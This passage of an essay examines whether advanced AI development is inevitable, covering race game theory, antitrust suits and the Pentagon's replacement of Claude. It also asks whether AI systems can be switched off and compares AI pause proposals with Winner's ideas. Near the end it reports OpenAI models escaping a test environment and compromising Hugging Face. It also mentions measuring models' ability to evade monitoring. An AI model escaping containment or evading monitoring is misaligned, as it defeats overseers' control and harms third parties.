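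Merton did not think people could end such cycles just by resolving to be more sensible. American bank runs became rare after the government began insuring deposits in the 1930s, because depositors no longer had to guess what the others would do.

In the 1990s, Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described a slower process. Engineers promise that a new technique will do something valuable. If companies and governments accept the promise, they put the technique on their agendas and assign money and staff to it. The promise then becomes a requirement. The engineers have to deliver, rival companies feel they need their own program in case the technique works, and anyone who stays out has to explain why.

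The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), treated Moore's law as a prediction of this kind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue. He later changed the period to two years. Chip companies planned their next products for the dates the law implied because they expected their competitors to do the same. MacKenzie concluded that the trend lasted partly because people believed it would.

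Moore's forecast doesn't quite fit Merton's idea, because it was not false when he made it. Belief alone also could not have made it come true. Makers of batteries and aircraft would have liked to double the performance of their products every two years, but chemistry and physics prevented it. Similarly, widespread belief in advanced AI can attract money and talent to the field, but it can't guarantee that the research will succeed.

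### A game with two developers

Whether belief in a race can create one depends on what a developer gains by racing. Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and each entry shows what a developer gets from its own choice:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows. On average, slowing yields 4p, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3.

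A developer that thinks its rival is as likely to slow as to race expects 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If both think this way, both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each would get if both slowed. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right. This is Merton's bank run with two depositors. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

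Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3. The expected payoff from racing is then 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from slowing for every possible p. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a developer that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing. Both developers again end up with 2, but this time correcting their beliefs about each other would not change the outcome.

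A penalty could change the result. If a regulator imposes a penalty f on anyone who races, slowing is best when p is at least 2 − f. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the required probability to 1/2, so the choice again depends on trust in the rival. A penalty above 2 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

Some smaller changes to the original game also matter:

| Change | Slowing is best if the rival slows with a probability of at least |
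|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Joint slowing pays 3.5 instead of 4 | 80% |
| Slowing alone costs 3 instead of paying 0 | 83% |
| Racing alone pays 5 instead of 3 | No probability is high enough |

A developer that thinks its rival is dangerous as well as fast will see losing to it as a real loss, as in the third row. The belief that someone worse will build AI therefore makes it harder for developers to slow down together, even when they would all prefer to. Having more rivals also makes it harder. If a developer has three rivals who decide independently, and one of them racing is enough to spoil the result, each must be about 87 percent likely to slow down for the developer to have good reason to do the same.

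Developers have more reason to slow down if they face the choice repeatedly. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, but the developers choose again every year, and a developer that catches its rival racing will race from then on. A developer that races while its rival slows then gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Slowing is worthwhile for a developer that values each year at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if developers can detect racing quickly and none can win so much in one year that the later years no longer matter.

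### Competition as selection

The strongest case that racing really pays comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015) he argued that military and economic competition limits which technologies a society can do without. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies adopt different technologies and ways of organizing themselves.
2. Some of these give an advantage in war or trade.
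3. Societies without them lose territory, wealth or influence, or copy their rivals to avoid this.
4. Over time the advantageous technologies spread, whether or not people wanted them.

Competition can spread a technology even if nobody believes the technology is inevitable. This argument also supplies a mechanism comparable to natural selection, which Winner's account of self-serving systems lacked. Snowmobiles spread among the Skolts partly through competition.

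On a larger scale, Japan could neglect military technology as long as it was isolated from stronger rivals. For more than two centuries its rulers largely shut out foreigners and tightly controlled gun-making, and its weapons fell far behind Europe's. In 1853 American warships arrived with demands that Japan could not safely refuse. About fifty years later Japan had a modern navy, which defeated Russia's.

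Milner and Solstad offer broader support in *Technological Change and the International System*, arguing that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology because countries don't want to be vulnerable to attack or coercion. But they also note that most countries rely on technology invented abroad. Their work therefore better explains why advanced AI would spread once it existed than why somebody must build it.

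Technological history is also more varied than a strict determinist would expect. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects cases of premodern societies taking surprisingly different technological paths, and suggests that more paths were open to them than we tend to assume. This is consistent with Dafoe's argument, since societies that rarely met had little reason to copy each other. The cases are therefore weak evidence about the United States and China, which watch each other closely.

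Selection has limits even among close rivals. It depends on competition, so competitors who agree on a rule and can enforce it are free of the pressure to break it. It also favors whatever gives an advantage, and an AI system that its owner can't control may not give one. Dafoe himself thought that determinism best explains large-scale change. It might be right about the next century but be little help in judging whether a particular company must train a larger model next year. A five-year delay would hardly show on that scale but could matter a great deal to people who needed the time to prepare.

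Developers also choose how they build AI. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends largely on what developers and societies decide, including how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A developer can accept this and still believe that somebody will build advanced AI, but can't consistently use that belief as an excuse for building it badly.

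### Which game are the companies playing?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no single company could risk slowing down alone. But this is also true in the stag hunt, where a company that slows down alone gets 0 and one that races alongside its rival gets 2.

The companies' willingness to accept joint limits doesn't settle the matter either. More than 1,200 employees signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In November OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability. In both games the players do better if they all slow down than if they all race, so people in either would have reason to support such proposals.

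The games differ in whether a developer would still slow down if it were sure its rivals would. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". Someone who thought racing was always the better choice would have little reason to expect this. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and September 2026 without waiting for its rivals.

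Anthropic has been more cautious. Quartz (2026) reported that the company believes a pause by one developer would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown needs several leading developers in different countries to stop on the same terms and check on one another. If this is a stag hunt, those checks could be enough, because they give each developer a reason to trust the others. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, someone would also have to punish developers who broke the agreement, if only by starting to race again.

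The evidence slightly favors the stag hunt, at least for short slowdowns among American companies, but it is thin. Signing a statement is easy, and the companies have not yet had to keep a joint limit that put much revenue at risk. The answer could also differ between companies, because a developer that has fallen behind may gain more than the leader from racing while everyone else slows.

### The antitrust suit of September 2026

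American law may also affect which game the companies are in. On September 18, 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. Huamani reported for the Associated Press that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and so reducing the value of the subscriptions.

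The plaintiffs relied mainly on public statements. On September 12 Amodei had published his essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day. The plaintiffs also cited the July statement. They object to private companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

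The suit does not establish that the companies made any such agreement. Rivals generally do not violate American antitrust law merely by holding the same opinion, even when they announce it on the same day. But the plaintiffs assume that AI companies can slow progress by agreeing to, which contradicts the claim that AI will come at its own pace whatever anyone does.

The risk of a lawsuit can also make cooperation less attractive. In the original game, if the risk of damages cuts the value of joint slowing from 4 to 3.5, a developer has to be 80 percent sure that its rival will also slow down, instead of 67 percent. If the risk cuts the value below 3, racing becomes the better choice however much the developers trust each other. The law would then have created a prisoner's dilemma, which legislators could remove by changing the law.

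Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one, because such powerful companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. His worry is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from newcomers. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation altogether, so it matters a good deal in this case who governs.

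### The United States and China

Even if American companies trusted one another, an agreement among them would not bind China. Amodei argued in January that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI has enormous economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a ban. He thought rivalry between companies within democracies was easier to handle because a common legal framework could cover them all.

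He proposed that democracies use export controls to gain a lead of a few years, then spend some of that time building AI more carefully. This would allow a limited slowdown without China's agreement. But it might also convince Chinese leaders that the United States is trying to win a race, which would give them another reason to hurry.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would consist of, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all those factors, nobody should assume the United States would still control it.

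These questions are about the payoff from racing while the other government slows. A large and lasting lead would make the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma, and each government would be right to race whatever it believed about the other. If the rival could catch up within months, or if the winner might lose control of what it had built, the payoff could be low enough to make the rivalry a stag hunt. Nobody knows which is true. If both governments assume the worst, they will race as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither will learn whether the other would have slowed.

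### Does talk of inevitability change decisions?

Research on how AI executives talk does not show that their claims of inevitability affect anyone's decisions. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analyzed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He labeled sentences by whether they expressed or questioned excessive trust in technology, and compared the totals. The executives differed widely, and their views moved further apart after the launch of ChatGPT. The most common pattern among the enthusiasts was to combine utopian promises with claims that progress is inevitable. Pérez-Urbina declined to speculate about effects on readers or society because his method could not detect them.

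Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that expectations of advanced AI could have large effects before the technology arrives. These effects would not necessarily speed its arrival, because people who believe that AI is about to transform their lives may organize against it. A confident prediction could therefore help to prevent what it predicts. His argument is theoretical, and he uses historical cases as illustrations. Amodei calls the idea that AI must end in doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but he doesn't apply the same suspicion to the idea that somebody must build it.

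The best evidence that belief in a race can change a decision dates from August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt. It warned that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly within reach and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. As Technology and Society recounts, the warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which set out to beat Germany to an atomic bomb. Germany, however, never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

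The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months before the letter. The case does not fit Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy perfectly, because the American program did not cause Germany to race. But a mistaken belief about Germany helped to produce the bomb, which then drew the Soviet Union into a real race.

In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who was working on the bomb at Los Alamos, learned that Germany had abandoned its program. He had joined only because he feared a German bomb, so he resigned. The war with Japan gave his colleagues another reason to continue, and almost all of them stayed.

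## Technological apraxia: can a system many depend on be switched off?

Competition can keep developers building a technology they would rather slow down. Everyone else may also be unable to give it up, because too much would stop working without it. Winner examined this dependence by looking at breakdowns. He borrowed the word "apraxia", the medical term for an inability to perform coordinated movements, to describe what happens when an important link in a technical system fails and the whole system stops or falls into disorder.

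Winner's example of an accidental breakdown was the blackout of November 1965. A wrongly set relay in Ontario cut off one power line, and the failure spread until about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States had no electricity, some for 13 hours. His example of a deliberate breakdown was the energy crisis after the Middle East war of 1973.

Veblen had made a similar argument about half a century earlier. He wrote that as industry became more specialized and standardized, it would tolerate less disturbance. He expected the disturbance to come from businessmen, who routinely held back production to keep prices up. Veblen called this sabotage and warned that even the usual amount of it might one day bring the whole system down.

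Winner added that the parts of such a system don't depend on one another equally. A household needs the electricity company, but losing one household would hardly affect the company. The danger lies where many things depend on one part, and engineers can often reduce it by providing a spare. After the 1965 blackout, American utilities set up a council to make the grid more reliable. This was the same council whose demand forecasts were badly wrong in the 1970s.

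### Recent breakdowns

In October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon's cloud service interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database that many other services used. Customers had trouble for about 15 hours. A month later, a settings file at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, doubled in size and crashed the software that read it. ChatGPT and X were among the services that failed, and most traffic took about three hours to recover.

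In November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every flight in the United States for four hours. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) describes this as only the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agency's first findings pointed to two sites, including a radio site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but did not attribute all of them to the stop.

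This is apraxia much as Winner described it. But the FAA could stop air traffic safely by keeping planes on the ground. A hospital can't safely lose power, so hospitals keep generators.

The outage record does not support Veblen's prediction that systems would become ever more fragile. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the American and British outages recorded by Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about failed services, have fallen since about 2022. Downdetector's research director described a cycle he had seen in banking, in which a bank spends less on resilience, outages gradually increase, customers complain and the bank invests again. But complaint counts are a poor guide to how much harm an outage does. Microsoft's email failed for almost 24 hours in the same week as the flight stop, and a day without email may now do an office more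 harm than it did ten years ago.

### From breakdown to dependence

Winner wrote that in a technological order all systems must keep running, because the alternative is disaster for the people who depend on them. That claim goes further than apraxia. A system may break down easily and still be easy to give up. To conclude that people can't switch a system off, one needs a longer argument:

1. Essential services rely on the system.
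2. Those services fail without it.
3. No substitute arrives before the failure does serious harm.
4. So nobody can switch the system off without serious harm.

Outages provide evidence for the first two premises but little about the third, because engineers spend an outage repairing the old system instead of replacing it. The conclusion also leaves open whether to switch the system off. People may have good reason to accept the damage of switching it off if leaving it on would do more harm.

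A working test is whether replacement takes less time than serious harm. Let R be the time people need to put a substitute in place and H the time from the switch-off until serious harm begins. If they get advance notice, N, they can start work on the substitute early, so they can switch the system off safely when

R < H + N

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses AI to order its medicines. The staff could return to ordering by phone in two days, and the shelves hold five days' supply, so the pharmacy passes the test even if the AI is switched off without notice. The software then proves so accurate that the hospital cuts its stock to one day's supply and lets go of the staff who knew the suppliers. Returning to the phone would now take ten days, so the pharmacy fails the test even though the software hasn't changed. It would pass again if it had ten days' notice.

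Sudden outages therefore make a planned withdrawal look harder than it would be, but they can also make it look easier, because people who know a service will return tomorrow can wait.

### Withdrawing a model or a supplier

The difficulty also depends on what people want to switch off. A training run is easiest to stop, since nobody relies on an unfinished model. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed its research but didn't cut off any customers.

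Withdrawing a model already in use is harder, but an older model or a rival's can often replace it. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government had lifted the restrictions by July 1 (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). Fable 5 had been available for only a few days before it was disabled, so hardly anyone could have reorganized their work around it. Withdrawing a model after two years of use would be a better test.

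The government's wider dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence about dropping a whole supplier. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk the following week and gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks.

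Civilian offices switched quickly. The Department of Health and Human Services shut off Claude at once and sent its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that after the switch, the chatbot's information ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. A diplomat who asked about recent events would have noticed the 13-month gap, but the department kept working.

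The military had more to replace. Before the ban, an official conceded to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses (*Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Claude was part of Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that helps analysts identify and rank targets. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the military kept using Claude in the campaign against Iran while waiting for a replacement. Commanders evidently thought that switching it off suddenly would be too disruptive.

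In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that installing another model was simple, but that rebuilding the procedures around it and getting security approval would take much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes might miss the different ones its replacement made.

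Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the change, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, according to Michael, the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to make the transition sound smooth. Even by his account, about a tenth of the work remained after the six months had passed. He also called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of which company made the model.

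So the military could replace its supplier with months of notice, but probably not overnight in the middle of a war. This was easier than it might be elsewhere because comparable models were available and the Pentagon mostly used Claude to summarize information, with no direct connection to weapons. The government also never gave up Claude completely. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered it in May and July, and a federal judge struck down part of the government's action in August. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September.

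### Withdrawing all AI of one kind

The agencies that dropped Claude replaced it with other language models. Giving up language models altogether would have been much harder, and no country has tried it.

Italy came closest to switching off such a system, though on a small scale. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

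Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools for getting around the block, so some programmers probably recovered because they had ChatGPT back. That makes the recovery less encouraging for anyone who wants to be able to switch AI off. Other coding assistants also remained available, and ChatGPT was only four months old. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, they found that the block hurt experienced programmers on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly did more and better work. The drop of one half is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much programmers depended on ChatGPT, and it is far too old to describe how much they depend on AI now.

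If all AI of one kind disappeared, people would usually have to do the work themselves, and they may have lost some of their skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. At that rate, unaided doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand.

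The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics became much busier, performing 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with the software. Tired or hurried doctors might therefore explain part of the decline. If the loss of skill is real, the clinics could still switch the software off and go on examining patients. Their examinations would be worse for a time, and nobody yet knows how quickly the doctors would regain their skill.

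### Which uses of AI pass the test?

Driverless taxis can be switched off easily. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from driving without a human on freeways, after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars. The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, which was five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo had also paused freeway rides in May and brought them back gradually from late July.

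Passengers in a hurry could still find a human driver. The pause may reduce safety, since Waymo calculates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure covers all its driving, not just freeways. Waymo would come closer to failing the test if robotaxis took so many passengers that cities lost most of their taxi drivers and cut their bus services.

Government chatbots can also be switched off, as long as other suppliers remain. The military could switch off the AI it uses for intelligence with several months' notice. Clinics can switch off AI in colonoscopy for now, but those that want to keep that option have a reason to make doctors do some examinations without it.

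Software development is closer to apraxia, especially where people leave much of the code review to AI, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. If that company lost its AI tools, its existing programs would keep running, so it could spend weeks relearning its own code, but it might have only days to repair a serious security flaw.

Cyber defense seems closest to failing, because defenders who gave up AI would still face attackers who had it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June, as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance was warning that AI could soon speed up both attack and defense. In November, Senator Mark Warner blamed recent outages on organizations rushing to patch flaws that AI tools find faster than companies can fix them. Downdetector's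 research director thought the timing was mostly a coincidence. But if Warner is even partly right about how fast AI finds flaws, security teams may soon be unable to keep up by hand, and advance notice of a shutdown would not help them if attackers kept their tools.

### Fear of breakdown

Fear of breakdown adds to the moral pressure to give a technology whatever it requires. Winner compared apraxia to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, a condition without government so terrible that people will accept almost any ruler to avoid it. The fear can therefore keep people from asking whether a system serves anyone well.

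An imagined breakdown protects a system from being switched off more than an actual one does, because nobody can inspect it. Actual breakdowns often have the opposite effect. The FAA had to explain its router, and California has told Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones before they return to the freeway. Even critics of a technology can add to its protection. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a very hostile essay about AI, predicted that the administration would almost certainly have to accept defeat because Claude was so deeply embedded in government. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work elsewhere within months.

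Operators who warn of disaster may still be right, and a regulator who ignored a power company's engineers would be foolish. But an operator who says a system can't be switched off should be able to say how long a replacement would take, how soon harm would begin and whether anyone has tried switching it off. If the operator doesn't know, that is a reason to look at the system more closely. The Pentagon found out how long it would take to replace Claude only because a quarrel forced it to try.

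## Winner's remedies compared with proposals to pause AI

Winner thought people should make such discoveries on purpose. In the last pages of *Autonomous Technology*, he proposed that they disconnect a technology for a while, observe what happens, and then decide whether they want it back. Before proposing this, he discussed several more conventional remedies and expressed doubts about all of them.

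Winner started from the idea that technologies work much like laws. A highway system or an assembly line determines where people go and what they do all day, but hardly anyone debates it beforehand. He compared this to the framers of the American constitution sleeping through their convention. He also argued that different ideas of social life need different technologies, so people who want to govern themselves should build systems that ordinary citizens can govern.

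### The conventional remedies

One remedy was participation. The people who will have to live with a technology should help to plan, build and control it. Winner also suggested three rules for designers:

- Nonexperts should be able to understand the technology.
- People should be able to change it later, so that it doesn't leave a permanent mark on their lives.
- Of two technologies, the one that makes people less dependent is better.

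Generative AI meets some of these rules better than others. The State Department replaced the model behind its chatbot within days, so that system was easy to change. But even the developers of a large model can't fully explain how it arrives at an answer.

Winner's last remedy was to recover a sense of which means are appropriate. He thought modern people adopt anything useful for some narrow purpose and have lost the ability to turn a technology down. The Amish have kept this ability. The New Atlantis describes how they weigh each new device, from roller skates to power tools, against their community's rule of life, and how different communities reach different answers. But the Amish have a shared rule to judge by, and a country whose citizens disagree about how to live would have to settle some of that disagreement before it could judge technologies the same way.

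Winner worried that with these proposals he had only found a way to "use my hat as a megaphone". Existing technologies already take up the space and resources, and reformers usually add something new and leave the old systems alone. No one knew how to build the alternatives either. The historian Lewis Mumford wanted to revive small-scale crafts, but the world that had supported them was gone. The counterculture of the 1960s had changed clothing and music, and managers were soon wearing bell-bottoms and medallions, but it had not changed the basic structures of life.

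Winner was probably too pessimistic about ordinary politics. Seattle's city council, for example, turned down two nuclear plants the year before his book appeared.

### Epistemological Luddism

The chemist Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had written that people can tear technology down and modify it "at will". Winner called this almost pure fantasy, because in practice people keep adding to their technologies. But he thought taking them apart could be a good way to learn about them. He called this method epistemological Luddism, after epistemology, the study of knowledge, and the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He didn't want anyone to use a sledgehammer, and he ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety.

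The procedure has four steps:

1. A group agrees in advance to do without a particular technology for a time.
2. Its members record the discomforts, habits and "needs" that emerge, much as a doctor might observe withdrawal from a drug.
3. They use these observations to work out how their routines and relationships had come to depend on the technology.
4. They decide whether to restore it, and in what form.

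Winner suggested that people try doing without cars, televisions and telephones. He also suggested that a school, factory or public agency could disconnect an important link in its own systems. He expected this to cause some chaos and make people ask what the institution was for. Nordmann quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner described a more modest version that would last "a week, a month or so". For years Winner had asked students to give up a technology they relied on for one week, write down what happened and discuss it in class.

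The observations can be hard to interpret. Someone who goes without glasses for a week will be miserable, but that shows only that glasses are useful. A short trial may also exaggerate how much people need a technology, because it ends before they have had time to adapt. The size of the group matters too. A student who gives up her phone while her friends keep theirs mostly learns what it is like to be left out, while a whole town without phones would learn more about what phones had replaced.

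Winner thought the most significant version required no action. People could refuse to repair technological systems as they broke down. He complained that cities spent enormous sums propping up freeways, suburbs, water supplies, power and sewers, and counted the spending as growth. He wrote that it might be better to "let dying artifice die".

Letting systems fail is much more dangerous than the four steps, and it conflicts with Winner's own condition about safety. A city that lets its sewers fail will spread disease, and the residents who can't afford to move will suffer most. Nobody has agreed to the experiment in advance or set a date for ending it.

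Disconnecting a system makes more sense when people can do without it. A household has no alternative to its sewer, but drivers can use other streets when a road closes. In 1986, San Francisco's voters refused to tear down the Embarcadero Freeway, which cut the city off from its waterfront. After an earthquake closed the freeway in 1989, the city managed without it, and in 1991 began to demolish it instead of repairing it.

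### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists describe an experiment quite close to Winner's procedure. Before the American elections of November 2018, they recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. About 61 percent would accept less than $102. The economists paid some of these people, chosen at random, to deactivate and compared them with the others.

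Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more watching television alone. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, and their views on political issues became less polarized. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app about 22 percent less than the comparison group.

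The continued drop in use is the closest thing here to Winner's fourth step. Most people went back to Facebook, but after living without it they chose to use it less. But the experiment left out people who wanted $102 or more to give it up, and they may have been the most attached to it.

A later and much larger study, part of the academics' work with Meta on the 2020 election, covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election, while the comparison group did so for only one week. Emotional well-being again improved slightly, but the effect on political polarization was close to zero, so the earlier result on polarization may not hold more generally.

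In both studies, most of the participants' friends stayed on the platforms, so the experiments measured the effects of one person leaving. The effects could be quite different if a whole school or town left. The researchers also decided in advance what to measure, while Winner hoped participants would notice things nobody had thought to ask about.

### Proposals to stop or limit AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. No leading developer stopped. In October 2025 the institute organized a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds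 people at almost all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so.

By November 2026 the heads of the companies were making their own proposals. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

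The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind guess among four options. If the probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2.

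Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three faults with this one. One is that developers calculate the loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, so it misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

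Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model, as Goodhart's law would suggest. A limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. He also wants to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

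Congress has a stricter option in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

| Proposal or action | Purpose | What stops | Who decides | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemological Luddism | Learn what a technology does to and for people | Use of an existing technology | The people who use it | A week, a month or so | The users want it back |
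| Open letter, 2023 | Write shared safety rules | Training beyond GPT-4 | Developers, or else governments | At least six months | No precise test |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Prevent unsafe superintelligence | Its development | Not specified | Open-ended | Scientific agreement and public support |
| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | Keep people in control | Progress past an agreed limit | Developers together | Open-ended | Adequate safeguards |
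| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Repair a failure of containment | Training, testing and tool use of its best models | OpenAI | Until October 1 | Gap closed and system retested |

All of the AI proposals would stop or limit the building of new models, while Winner wanted people to stop using technologies they already had. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, a student who relied on a chatbot for her essays could keep using it, and nobody would learn how she wrote without it. A school that gave up chatbots for a month would not learn whether the next model might escape from its test environment. People could use both methods to answer these different questions.

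### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. By August 18, when it announced these measures, it had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

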